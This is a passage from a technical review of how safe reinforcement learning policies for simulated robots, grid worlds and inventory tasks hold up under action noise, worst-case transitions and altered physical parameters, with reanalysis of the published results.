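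The costs also vary erratically as $\alpha$ changes, which suggests that the outcome of a single training run depends a lot on chance. The entropy results include a second set of guides with $\alpha=0$. In the first environment, the second guide's worst-case cost was 147.4, compared with 805.1 for the $\alpha=0$ guide in the table. With the second guides as the baseline, disturbed training helped in only 4 of 12 cases in the first environment, down from 8, but in all 12 in the third, up from 7. Zubia and colleagues warn that one batch of guides is too few to compare values of $\alpha$, so the table can show that a particular guide is robust but not that 0.29 is a better setting than 0.17.

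Training with action noise can help against changes in mass, despite the limits described above. One likely reason is that a guide with noisy actions has to keep its distance from hazards, and the extra room remains useful when the robot becomes heavy or slippery. The blending formula may also contribute. At $\alpha=0.29$ it shrinks the guide's own command to 71% of its size, so the guide trains with a robot that responds weakly, as a heavy robot would.

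The paper also proves a theorem about safe transfer. If the possible target environments differ from the training environment by a bounded amount, then for some distance $\delta$, any guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the training dynamics is also safe in every target. The proof assumes that the target's budget is no tighter than in training and that the guide can recover all the safety-relevant information from its observations in the target. The theorem does not specify how much action noise corresponds to a given $\delta$. Zubia and colleagues note that such a link exists only in special cases, so they measured the effect instead.

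A robust guide may still supervise a student poorly. During training, the student drives until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. In Zubia and colleagues' experiments, the guide trained at $\alpha=0.29$ in the first environment kept its own worst-case cost to 3.2. But when it supervised a student that chose its actions partly at random, the student's first-epoch cost under the worst combination of mass and friction was 195% higher than that of a student learning from scratch. A guide that stays safe by avoiding difficult situations may not have learned how to get a student out of one.

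Zubia and colleagues got much better results from a different transfer, in which a guide trained with random noise at $\alpha=0.29$ in the second environment supervised a student in a robot with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, apparently the hardest combination. The student's first-epoch change was close to −100%. The noise-trained guide was a better supervisor than the comparison guide in both the 2024 and 2025 versions. The comparison guide was trained without noise in the 2024 version and came from an earlier published method in the 2025 version.

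### Falls during training under increasing noise

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) raised the noise in steps and counted the resulting harm, so their experiment looks much more like a perturbation test. Their method aims to train simulated walking and running robots with as few falls as possible. When a robot leaves a designated safe region, a separate controller called a recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it back upright. The method has no cost budget, so there is no overshoot to report.

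For the noise experiment, they used a version of HalfCheetah in which a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. They added Gaussian noise to every action from both the main policy and the recovery policy. At each noise scale, they trained ten policies from different random seeds, which determine the network's starting values and the other chance events in a run.

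| Standard deviation of noise | Falls during training: mean ± s.d. | Standard error | Reward: mean ± s.d. | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 67 | 4,609 ± 1,062 | 336 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 84 | 4,212 ± 587 | 186 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 104 | 2,813 ± 981 | 310 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 571 | 1,863 ± 542 | 171 |

The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. Falls rose from 164 without noise to 388 at 0.10, which looks like a large increase. But the uncertainties of the two means combine to

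$$\sqrt{67^2+104^2}\approx124,$$

so the rise of 224 falls is only about 1.8 standard errors. If the noise had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still turn up roughly one time in eleven. Even that figure is approximate, because fall counts cannot be negative and a standard deviation above the mean indicates that a few very bad runs dominate.

Reward fell by 1,796 points, or 3.9 standard errors, between noise levels of 0 and 0.10. The robot therefore clearly runs worse at 0.10, while the evidence that it also falls more often is only suggestive. At 0.05, neither measure differs reliably from the noise-free runs.

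The method broke down at a noise level of 0.20. Daneshmand and colleagues report this result in their text but omit it from their table. They call it a known failure outside the method's working range, because the noise was by then about as large as the recovery policy's own actions. It is the most informative result for safety testing because it shows roughly where the protection stops working. Falls increased by 2.6 standard errors over the noise-free runs, despite the enormous spread in the results. The 1,659 falls were still well below the 5,505 that standard PPO, a common learning algorithm, averaged in a comparable batch with neither noise nor a recovery policy.

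The maximum size of the safe region affected the number of falls at least as much as moderate noise did. In the noise runs, the region could grow to a radius of 3.2, so the recovery policy took over later than in the main experiments, where the radius grew to 2.0. Without noise, the same method averaged 15 falls with the smaller region and ten times as many with the larger one. By comparison, raising the noise from 0 to 0.10 slightly more than doubled the falls.

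Daneshmand and colleagues retrained at every noise scale and counted falls over all 8 million training steps, so none of these numbers describes a frozen policy. The 388 falls at 0.10 come from policies that could adapt to that noise throughout training. A policy trained without noise and then exposed to it might do better or worse. The totals also don't distinguish between noise that unbalances the runner, noise that slows its learning, and noise that makes the recovery policy fail to prevent falls.

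The paper does evaluate frozen policies elsewhere, with the recovery policy switched off and no added noise. On HalfCheetah, the finished SafeExplorer policies had a reward of 4,585 ± 1,320 and fell 52 ± 101 times over the evaluation. Those runs show how well the policies perform without the recovery policy, but not how much noise they can tolerate.

Repeating the noise experiment with frozen policies would take much less compute. The tester would take the ten policies trained without noise, run each at noise levels of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and count falls per episode. Each policy would serve as its own baseline, so differences between seeds would not obscure the comparison as they do in the table. The tester could also run everything twice, first with noise on the main policy's actions alone and then with noise on the recovery policy's actions as well, to see which controller fails first.

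## Grid worlds with random and worst-case transitions

In a very small world, a tester can write the dynamics as a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The tester can then change any entry, which is impossible in most car or robot simulators. Bossens ran such tests on frozen policies with a cost budget, increasing the perturbation in steps. His two grids have only 25 cells each, so simple arithmetic can reconstruct much of what happened in them.

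### Two grids and four tests

In both grids, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner as quickly as possible. It moves one cell left, right, up or down at a time, so the shortest route takes eight moves. Each step on a grey or red cell adds to the cost.

The first grid has six grey cells, each with a cost of 1. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the budget is 3.0. The second grid has seven grey cells with a cost of 0.1 and four red cells with a cost of 1. Its episodes last at most 100 steps, and its budget is 0.4, so four steps on grey cells use it up and a single step on a red cell exceeds it.

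| Test | Grid | What the tester sets | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | First | How often a move succeeds | Which moves fail |
| 1B | First | How many state-action pairs are altered; moves succeed 80% of the time | Which pairs, and where each one leads |
| 2A | Second | How often a move succeeds | Which moves fail |
| 2B | Second | How many states are altered, and where failed moves lead in them; moves succeed 50% of the time | Which states, and which moves fail |

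The changes in test 1B persist. If the action "up" in a particular cell is randomly selected and given a leftward offset, "up" in that cell leads left every time the move succeeds.

For test 2B, Bossens drew arrows on the grid to mark the worst place a failed move could lead. When a move fails in an altered state, the agent follows the arrow. Bossens calls these transitions worst-case, but the arrows are the same for every policy and moves still fail at random, so the noise in 2B is partly random. An adversary trained against a particular policy might find worse transitions.

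### From random wandering to a frozen policy

The experiment had three phases. In the first, an agent that chose its actions uniformly at random wandered through the grid, and Bossens estimated the nominal model from where its moves led. The number of times the agent tried each action in each cell set the radius of the uncertainty set, by the formula given earlier. An agent can only stay put or reach one of four neighbouring cells, so he counted five possible outcomes per move instead of 25. With 100 state-action pairs and 90% confidence, the formula becomes

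$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{20.7}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tries. About 42 tries give a radius of 0.7, and about 2,900 give 0.085.

On the first grid, the agent explored for 100 episodes with moves that succeeded 80% of the time, and the radius was between 0.25 and 0.7. On the second, it explored for 10,000 episodes with moves that always succeeded, and the radius was only 0.03 to 0.085.

In the second phase, each of six algorithms trained for 5,000 episodes, and repeated this 20 times from scratch:

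- Unconstrained (PG in the paper) maximises reward and ignores cost.
- Constrained (CPG) adds the Lagrangian penalty for cost and trains on unperturbed dynamics.
- Robust value trains on the dynamics in the uncertainty set that lower the reward most.
- Robust constraint trains on the dynamics in the set that raise the cost most.
- Robust Lagrangian trains on the dynamics in the set that are worst for reward minus the cost penalty.
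- Adversarial (Adversarial RCPG) has the same target as robust Lagrangian, but a second neural network gradually learns the harmful dynamics.

The three "robust" algorithms are versions of the robust constrained policy gradient, which Russel, Benosman and Van Baar introduced in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020). For each state and action, the robust Lagrangian version solves

$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\big[\hat V(s')-\lambda\hat C(s')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|P-\hat P\|_1\le\alpha,$$

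where $\hat V(s')$ and $\hat C(s')$ are the estimated future reward and cost from the next cell $s'$. The solution takes up to $\alpha/2$ of the probability away from the best-looking next cells and gives it to the worst-looking one. With a radius of 0.7, up to 35% of moves go there. The robust value version leaves out $\hat C$, and the robust constraint version uses $\hat C$ alone.

The estimates can be wrong, especially early in training. If the estimate for one harmless cell is far too low, the transitions from all the neighbouring cells suddenly lead there, and the policy has to learn while the dynamics keep changing abruptly. The adversarial version starts from the nominal model and changes the dynamics in small steps, and its own multiplier penalises it for leaving the uncertainty set. On the first grid, it trained much more smoothly than the three robust versions. Bossens and Nitanda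 later also trained a policy against learned adversarial dynamics.

In the third phase, Bossens froze the policies and tested them greedily, so each policy always took its most probable action. Each policy ran for 50 episodes at every setting of every test. With 20 runs per algorithm, that makes 1,000 episodes per algorithm and setting, but the 50 episodes of one run share a policy, so each algorithm has 20 independent results for comparison.

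### The penalised return

Bossens summarises each test with the penalised return,

$$R_{\text{pen}}=V-500\,\max(0,\,C-d),$$

where $V$ is the total reward, $C$ the total cost and $d$ the budget. The factor of 500 is the largest value that the multiplier $\lambda$ could reach in training. A policy under its budget gets no credit for the unused part, while an overshoot of 0.2 costs it 100 points.

The budget in this formula differs from the one in training. Training discounts later steps with $\gamma=0.99$, but the tests count every step in full, so Bossens multiplies the budget by

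$$\frac{T}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{\,T-1}}.$$

This raises the budget from 3.0 to 6.9 on the first grid and from 0.4 to 0.63 on the second.

The conversion is correct for costs spread evenly over the whole episode, but an agent that heads straight for the goal incurs its costs in the first few steps, where discounting has little effect. If it crossed all six grey cells of the first grid on an eight-move route, its discounted cost would be about 5.7, nearly twice the training budget. Its undiscounted cost would be 6, which passes the test. An agent can exceed the test budget on this grid only by staying on a grey cell for more than one step or returning to one.

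The paper also states the first grid's budget inconsistently, as 3.0 in the text and as an average of four grey cells in the caption to the grid's drawing. Neither value matches the 6.9 that follows from the conversion.

| Algorithm | 1A: success rate varied | 1B: random offsets | 2A: success rate varied | 2B: worst-case arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −9,443.7 ± 6,307.1 | −8,686.0 ± 5,718.3 | −512.4 ± 299.0 | −2,395.5 ± 546.5 |
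| Constrained | −133.6 ± 20.2 | −123.5 ± 18.7 | −259.1 ± 218.3 | −1,681.6 ± 421.2 |
| Robust value | −4,825.8 ± 4,537.9 | −4,751.3 ± 3,965.5 | −275.7 ± 224.0 | −1,825.0 ± 391.8 |
| Robust constraint | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −735.3 ± 312.2 | −30.6 ± 8.1 | −1,259.3 ± 101.2 |
| Robust Lagrangian | −190.5 ± 9.2 | −273.9 ± 81.7 | −316.8 ± 282.0 | −1,451.0 ± 221.9 |
| Adversarial | −76.7 ± 20.2 | −71.9 ± 18.9 | −48.1 ± 9.7 | −1,437.2 ± 107.4 |

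The ± values appear to be standard errors over the 20 training runs, as in the paper's graphs. The scores fit a reward of −1 per step, since an agent that never reaches the goal on the first grid and incurs no penalty would score exactly −200.

The reward alone cannot fall below −200 on the first grid or −100 on the second, so any lower score means some runs went over budget. A higher score is ambiguous. On the second grid, −48 could come from an agent that finishes quickly but goes slightly over budget, or from a mix of agents that reach the goal and agents that never do.

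### Policies that stay safe by never arriving

In test 1A, the robust constraint policies scored −200.0 with no variation. They used all 200 steps without reaching the goal and incurred no penalty, so they would look perfectly safe if only their cost were reported. Bossens attributes this result to training that found paths around the grey cells but none that came closer to the goal.

A later theoretical result may help explain why training stopped there. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* proves that policy gradient methods for this kind of Lagrangian problem can get trapped in suboptimal solutions, because they add together gradients that conflict. On the grid, one gradient might pull the agent towards the goal while another pulls it away from the grey cells in between. The proof does not show that these particular policies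 were trapped this way.

The best algorithm on the first grid probably produced idle policies too. Suppose that each of its trained policies either reaches the goal after about 12 steps or never reaches it. If 13 of 20 policies arrive and 7 do not, the mean score is

$$-\frac{13\times12+7\times200}{20}=-77.8,$$

with a standard error of 20.6. The adversarial algorithm's reported score is −76.7 ± 20.2. Swapping the numbers, so that 7 arrive and 13 do not, gives −134.2 with the same standard error, and the constrained algorithm's reported score is −133.6 ± 20.2. Other mixtures could produce similar averages, but the fit is close enough to suggest that the adversarial algorithm's lead in 1A came from reaching the goal more often, with little difference in safety.

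Staying idle is also no longer safe when the environment can move the agent. In test 1B, the robust constraint score fell from −200 to −735, so some of these runs went over budget. A random offset can move an idle agent onto a grey cell, and the agent may not have learned how to leave. The score implies an average overshoot of at least 1.07, counting runs within budget as zero. Bossens nevertheless describes this algorithm as satisfying the constraint on the first grid. That can still be consistent with the score, because a run well under budget lowers the average cost but does not offset another run's penalty.

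The enormous negative scores in the table have a simpler cause, which seems to be one or two very bad runs out of 20. When 19 runs score the same and one scores lower by $D$, the mean drops by $D/20$, and the standard error is also $D/20$. In test 1A, the robust value algorithm has a mean of −4,826 and a standard error of 4,538, which fits 19 runs at about −290 and one run some 90,000 points lower. An agent that spent all 200 steps on a grey cell would lose 96,500 points in penalties, so one of the 20 policies seems to have stayed on a grey cell in nearly every episode. The unconstrained algorithm's score fits two such policies.

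Greedy testing may have made policies more likely to get stuck. In training, a policy chooses its actions partly at random, so it eventually leaves any cell by chance. A greedy policy that ranks a useless move highest repeats it until the episode ends. Testing policies greedily still makes sense if they will be deployed that way. A one-in-twenty chance of training a policy that gets stuck is more useful to know than the average score.

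### The same grid with random and directed failures

Tests 2A and 2B use the same grid, the same budget and the same frozen policies, which makes them the cleanest comparison in the paper. The reward on this grid lies between −100, when the agent never arrives, and −8, when it takes the shortest route without a slip. Each penalised return therefore fixes the average overshoot within narrow limits. For the best score in 2B, the limits are

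$$\frac{1259.3-100}{500}=2.32\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1259.3-8}{500}=2.50.$$

| Algorithm | Implied overshoot in 2A | Implied overshoot in 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.82–1.01 | 4.59–4.78 |
| Constrained | 0.32–0.50 | 3.16–3.35 |
| Robust value | 0.35–0.54 | 3.45–3.63 |
| Robust constraint | 0–0.05 | 2.32–2.50 |
| Robust Lagrangian | 0.43–0.62 | 2.70–2.89 |
| Adversarial | 0–0.08 | 2.67–2.86 |

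Even the winner of 2B fails, with a true average cost at least 1.7 over the budget of 0.63. These averages count runs within budget as having zero overshoot, but costs are never negative, so counting how far those runs fall under budget would lower an average by at most 0.63. Each score averages over all the settings of a test, so a policy might still pass when only a few states have arrows.

The failures in 2A and 2B also have different patterns. In 2A, the random test, the constrained algorithm scored −259 with a standard error of 218, which fits 19 runs at about −41 and one run about 4,370 points lower. That gap is close to the 4,685-point penalty for standing on a grey cell for 100 steps. In 2B, the directed test, the robust constraint algorithm averaged −1,259 with a standard error of only 101, so most of its runs must have failed, although its policies had looked sound before this test.

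The random test predicted the ranking fairly well. In both tests, the robust constraint algorithm came first, the adversarial one second and the unconstrained one last. But in the racing experiment of Pan and colleagues, two policies swapped ranks when adversarial actions replaced random ones. A tester who chose among these six algorithms using 2A would have picked the winner of 2B, but would have been wrong to deploy it where the arrows apply.

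Most of the differences within 2B are too small to trust. The winner beat the adversarial algorithm by 178 points (standard error 148) and the plain constrained algorithm by 422 points (standard error 433). Twenty runs therefore do not show that any kind of robust training helped against the arrows, compared with constrained training on the unperturbed grid.

No single kind of robust training won every test. Bossens ranks the adversarial algorithm best overall because it came first or second in all four grid tests and in a fifth test about stock-keeping. In that test, an agent orders goods under a purchasing limit and faces nine combinations of mean and spread in customer demand. The robust Lagrangian algorithm won with 31.8 ± 26.3. The adversarial algorithm came second with −3,059 ± 1,342, which was not reliably better than the constrained algorithm's −3,977 ± 1,244. The robust constraint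 algorithm, which won in 2A and 2B, scored −7,812 and beat only the unconstrained one.

Some of the extra harm in 2B comes from more frequent failures rather than their direction, because test 2A averages over several success rates while moves in 2B always fail half the time. A fairer baseline for 2B would be the same grid with a 50% success rate and no arrows.

### Perturbations far outside the training set

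The wandering agent on the second grid saw moves that always succeeded, so its nominal model puts almost all the probability on the intended cell. In an altered state of 2B, half of that probability goes to the cell under the arrow. The L1 distance between the two is

$$|0.5-1|+|0.5-0|=1.0,$$

unless the arrow happens to point where the agent wanted to go. Training allowed at most 0.085. The test is therefore about 12 times larger than the widest perturbation the robust policies prepared for, and 33 times larger than the narrowest.

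With a radius of 0.085, a move can fail at most 4.25% of the time. Suppose a route passes through a cell where a failed move puts the agent on red, and the agent returns and tries again after each failure. If a move fails with probability $f$, the agent lands on red an average of $f/(1-f)$ times before it gets past. At $f=0.0425$ this average is 0.044, so nine such cells on one route would use up nearly all of the training budget of 0.4. At $f=0.5$ the average is 1, and a single such cell exceeds the budget. Even perfect training against the uncertainty set would therefore do little to keep a policy away from the red cells, and the policy would fail in 2B as a result.

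This is consistent with the theory. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* describes the guarantee as covering only models inside the uncertainty set. A failure in 2B therefore doesn't show whether the algorithms handled the models inside their set. Testing that requires perturbing the dynamics by no more than 0.085.

The uncertainty set was small because 10,000 episodes of data left very little uncertainty in the estimated model. A small set is appropriate if the data come from the environment where the agent will work. If they come from a simulator, the size of the set doesn't reflect how much the simulator differs from reality. Collecting more simulated data would make the policy less robust to that difference, because the set would shrink further.

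Policies do not always fail when the test transitions fall outside the training set. In test 1B, an altered pair sends the 80% of moves that would have succeeded to a different cell. This is an L1 distance of 1.6 unless the random offset matches the intended move, whereas training on the first grid allowed at most 0.7. The adversarial algorithm's average cost still stayed within budget, even under severe perturbations. The alterations pointed in random directions, and the budget of 6.9 was loose. Test 2A also leaves the training set once moves succeed less than about 96% of the time, but two algorithms had almost no overshoot.

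Distance alone is also a poor measure of difficulty because it doesn't reflect where failed moves lead. At a 50% success rate, the L1 distance from the nominal model is 1.0 whether a failed move leaves the agent in place or lands it on red every time. Reporting only the size of the perturbation omits the destination of failed moves, which caused the damage in 2B.

2B may be too hard for any policy. If every route to the goal, and every way of staying put, costs more than 0.63 under the arrows, no policy can pass, though the test can still rank them. With only 25 cells, a linear program can easily settle this by finding the lowest achievable cost exactly. Comparing each policy's cost with that minimum would show how much of the harm a better policy could have avoided.

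## Changing a simulator's physical parameters by steps

In a parameter test, the tester changes the simulator once, before the episode starts, and keeps the change until the end. This models a lasting fault, such as a robot leg made slightly too long, better than noise that changes at every step. The tester then repeats the episode with increasingly large changes to see how far the simulator can differ from the nominal model before the policy exceeds its safety budget.

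### A shift that lasts the whole episode

Suppose the delivery cart from the worked example drives on a sloping floor that pushes it 0.12 metres sideways at every step, and a coin toss before each episode decides which way the floor slopes. Half the episodes then reproduce the attack exactly, and the cart goes over the kerb at step 18. With a new toss at every step, the cart is over the limit on only about one step in 100,000. Any single push has the same odds in both tests, but the fixed slope is worse because its pushes never cancel.

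Two episodes, one for each slope, therefore expose a failure that 100 episodes with the slope chosen by coin toss at every step would probably not reveal. A disturbance that varies over time can still be worse than a fixed shift, though. For example, pushes timed to a pole's sway make it swing further and further, whereas a steady push only tilts it.

Parameter tests under a safety constraint go back to *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020). An earlier DeepMind paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019), had tested whether policies keep their *reward* when the dynamics change, on nine tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The 2020 paper added constraints, and Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues knew of no earlier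 study of how such changes affect a policy's ability to satisfy them. They trained a policy with a constraint, froze it, then recorded its reward and overshoot as they altered a simulated cart with a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The altered parameters included the pole's mass and the walker's thigh length. They counted negative overshoot as zero.

### Distortion levels and corners

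Bossens and Nitanda use a graded version of the test, which they adapted from earlier work by Wang and Petrik. Each parameter $\xi$ has a nominal value $\xi_c$ and a range from $\xi_{\text{low}}$ to $\xi_{\text{high}}$, which is also the range that their robust algorithms train against. At *distortion level* $x$, between 0 and 1, the tester sets the parameter to

$$\xi_c+x^2(\xi_{\text{high}}-\xi_c)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \xi_c+x^2(\xi_{\text{low}}-\xi_c).$$

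For example, one of their tasks has a coefficient with a nominal value of −2 and a range from −2.5 to −1.5. At $x=0.5$, the coefficient moves a quarter of the way to an edge, to −2.125 or −1.875. If the eleven levels are evenly spaced, the average shift is only 35% of the way to the edge, and eight levels stay in the inner half of the range. An average over all levels therefore reflects mostly mild shifts.

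With several parameters, the tester also has to choose whether to increase or decrease each one. A heavy robot may fail on a slippery floor even if a heavy robot on a rough floor and a light robot on a slippery floor would not. Wang and Petrik test one combination of directions at each level. Bossens and Nitanda test all $2^n$ combinations for $n$ parameters, which are the corners of a box that grows with $x$.

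| Task | Cost of one step | Parameters | Corners per level | Episodes per policy and corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Speed of the cart minus 0.15 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Inventory | 0.01 × (transaction squared − stock) | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 3-D inventory | For each of three goods, sales minus half the stock | 6 | 64 | 10 |

The budget is zero in every task, and the third task has a separate constraint for each good. A step can have a negative cost, which offsets the positive cost of other steps. In Cartpole, a step at a speed of 0.05 cancels out a later step at 0.25, apart from a small effect of discounting.

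### Balancing a pole on a slow cart

In Cartpole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. It earns one point per step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The speed limit conflicts with the task because the cart sometimes has to move quickly to catch a falling pole.

The four parameters scale the simulator's predictions rather than change physical properties such as the pole's length. The simulator predicts the next position, speed, angle and angular speed from the usual physics, and the tester multiplies each prediction by its own factor $1+\delta$. A positive $\delta$ moves the quantity away from zero in proportion to its size, much as worn steering does to the delivery cart. A negative $\delta$ moves it towards zero, which may help the policy, so some of the 16 corners are probably easier than the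 undistorted task.

If nothing corrects it, a fixed factor of 1.01 at every step multiplies a quantity by 2.7 over 100 steps. If a coin toss instead chose between +1% and −1% at each step, the quantity would usually end within about 10% of where it started. Bossens and Nitanda made the range of $\delta$ five times as wide as Wang and Petrik had, and shortened the episodes so that a policy could still satisfy the constraint.

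Their main algorithm is MDPO (mirror descent policy optimisation), which improves the policy at each update while penalising large departures from the previous policy. They compare it with PPO and a Monte Carlo method. Each algorithm is tested with and without a constraint, and with and without robust training. The table shows four versions of MDPO, with the average penalised return across all tested environments and the lowest in any one environment.

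| Version of MDPO | Mean after 20,000 training steps | Lowest | Mean after 200,000 training steps | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −567.7 ± 146.6 | −1,827.5 | −231.1 ± 69.9 | −819.0 |
| Robust, unconstrained | −427.9 ± 169.0 | −2,369.0 | −425.9 ± 146.5 | −2,196.0 |
| Constrained | 35.5 ± 1.7 | 8.6 | 36.1 ± 3.9 | −17.8 |
| Robust, constrained | 34.3 ± 1.1 | 25.3 | 37.3 ± 1.9 | 12.3 |

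The constraint made by far the largest difference. Robust training without a constraint protects only the reward, and it did not reliably reduce the harm. Its lowest score was worse in four of the six comparisons across three algorithm families and two training lengths.

Among the constrained policies, robust training changed the lowest score much more than the mean. After 200,000 steps, the means of the plain and robust versions differ by only 1.2 points, but the robust version's lowest score is 30 points higher. The plain policies earned a reward of at least 35.2 in every environment, so their lowest score of −17.8 implies a penalty of at least 53 points in that environment. By the same reasoning, the robust policies had a penalty of at least 17 points in at least one environment. Both versions therefore went over budget in at least one environment, the robust one probably by less.

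Longer training worsened the policies' results in the worst environments. Between 20,000 and 200,000 training steps, the constrained policies' average reward rose from 37.3 to 42.5, while their lowest penalised return fell from 8.6 to −17.8. The robust policies showed the same pattern. This fits the earlier argument that optimisation uses spare budget to increase reward.

The constrained Monte Carlo policies kept to the speed limit best, even though they had no robust training. After 200,000 steps, their penalised return equalled their ordinary return, both on average (29.7) and at the lowest (21.6), so they incurred almost no penalty at any parameter setting. But they achieved this partly by sacrificing performance on the task. The reward is one point per step, so their low return means that the pole fell or the cart left the track sooner than under the other constrained policies.

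The ± values in the table measure variation between test environments, whereas those in Bossens's grid worlds appear to measure variation between training runs. The table's values therefore do not show whether a difference would persist if the algorithms were trained again. The lowest scores appear to be averages over the ten training runs in the worst environment, so one policy could have done much worse than the other nine.

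### Giving credit for unused budget

The ordinary penalised return ignores unused budget, so Bossens and Nitanda add a *signed* version:

$$R_{\text{pen}}^{\pm}=V-\lambda_{\max}\sum_j C_j,$$

where $V$ is the reward, $C_j$ is the cost under constraint $j$ with a budget of zero, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the fixed penalty factor. Their reason for the signed version is that tests may not include the worst dynamics in the range, and real dynamics may lie outside it. A policy with unused budget is more likely to survive both.

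In Cartpole, the constrained policies' signed return exceeded their ordinary return by 54 points after 200,000 steps. The gap was 69.5 points for the robust constrained policies. Robust training therefore left more of the budget unused, which is consistent with its better result in the worst environment.

The 3-D inventory task shows what can go wrong with this score. A policy trades three goods and should sell no more than half the stock of each. Some versions of MDPO use an *augmented* Lagrangian, which adds to the slowly changing multiplier a penalty that rises as soon as the policy violates a constraint. After 400,000 training steps, the results were as follows.

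| Version of MDPO | Signed mean | Signed lowest | Ordinary mean | Ordinary lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −23,124 | −31,350 | −23,336 | −31,353 |
| Robust, unconstrained | −27,546 | −35,650 | −27,679 | −35,652 |
| Constrained | 1,604 | −4,505 | −1,139 | −5,469 |
| Robust, constrained | 1,100 | −3,951 | −2,198 | −5,526 |
| Constrained, augmented | 6,319 | 1,556 | −1,146 | −4,664 |
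| Robust, constrained, augmented | 5,684 | 902 | −928 | −3,118 |

The augmented version without robust training ranks first on the signed score, while the one with robust training ranks first on the ordinary score. The non-robust version had a signed score of at least 1,556 in every environment, including the one where its ordinary score was −4,664. It clearly broke a constraint there, but unused budget, possibly from another product or another training run, more than offset the violation in the signed total. Because spare budget for one product doesn't fix a shortage of another, the signed score should supplement the ordinary score rather than replace it.

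Averaging over corners can hide violations in a similar way. Bossens and Nitanda write that the robust augmented version satisfies all the constraints except at the highest distortion levels. Its mean reward was 26 and its mean ordinary score was −928, which implies an average penalty of about 954. The largest penalty in any environment was probably a little over 3,100, so at least roughly 30% of the environments must have had penalties. The mismatch probably arises because their graphs show the mean cost over all the corners at each level, which can be below the limit even when some corners are above it.

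The single-product inventory task is a much weaker test of robustness because the policies already fail without distortion. After 16,000 training steps, even the best policies had a cost between 2 and 3 at every distortion level, against a budget of zero. After 400,000 steps, six of the eight constrained algorithms had an average penalised return of about −838. This agreement suggests that they had reached the best achievable result, and that perhaps no policy can satisfy the constraint.

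The published results for this task also contain discrepancies. According to the text, robust MDPO with the ordinary Lagrangian performs best after 400,000 steps, but its score in the table is −932.5, worse than the scores of most of the constrained algorithms. The row for unconstrained MDPO is identical after 16,000 and 400,000 steps, which may be a copying error.

### Where corner tests can miss the worst case

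Bossens and Nitanda warn that the lowest score in their tests may not come from the worst environment in the range. Testing corners is enough if increasing any one parameter, with the others fixed, always raises or always lowers the cost. The cart on the sloping floor meets this condition because a steeper slope towards the kerb always pushes it further right. In other systems, the cost can peak between the extremes. For example, a walking robot might sway most at a medium weight, when its natural rhythm matches its stride, and walk steadily when lighter or heavier.

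The eleven levels cover some of the interior, but only along lines from the centre to the corners. All the parameters move the same fraction of the way to their edges, so the tests never combine a large change in one with a small change in another. In Cartpole, the tests cover 161 different environments, since the 16 corners coincide at level zero. A grid with five values for each parameter would need 625 environments in Cartpole and 15,625 in the 3-D inventory task. Searching around the worst corner found, changing one parameter at a time, would supplement the tests with less computation than a grid.

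Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, also object that training methods that evaluate a finite set of perturbed models may miss a worst case that lies between them. They instead weight each possible next state in proportion to $e^{-\eta v}$, where $v$ is the state's estimated value and $\eta$ controls how strongly this favours bad outcomes. With $\eta=1$, a state worth one point less gets 2.7 times as much weight. This approximates the worst case over all dynamics within a given distance of the nominal model, without listing them. But it helps the training algorithm more than the tester, who still has to choose specific environments for running the finished policy.

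Keeping parameters fixed throughout an episode also leaves out dynamics that change during it, so a policy can pass at every combination of extreme parameter values and still fail when the floor is slippery only at the bends.

### Longer poles and heavier bodies

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduced tests that vary one physical property of each robot, and *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) reused them. Both use the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with safety constraints. A cart has to swing a pole upright, and a walker and a four-legged robot each have a walking task and a running task.

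| Robot | Source of cost | Parameter varied | Nominal value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Cart outside a set range | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Walker | Joint moving too fast | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Four-legged robot | Joint bent too far | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget allows a robot to be in an unsafe state for 100 of them. Queeney and Benosman deliberately made the constraints tight. For each task, they compared four definitions of an unsafe state and chose the strictest one under which a constrained policy could still earn about as much reward as an unconstrained one. No definition met this condition in the two running tasks, so they chose the one with the smallest gap in reward.

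For each task, they trained five policies with each method for a million steps, then ran every policy for 10 episodes at each parameter value, which gives only a rough estimate of its average cost. They then counted how often the policies stayed within the cost budget across all tasks and test environments.

| Training method | Within budget | Reward relative to standard | Cost relative to standard |
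|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomising a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Random shifts of the next state, averaged | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Randomising the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Random shifts, weighted towards bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary takes 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
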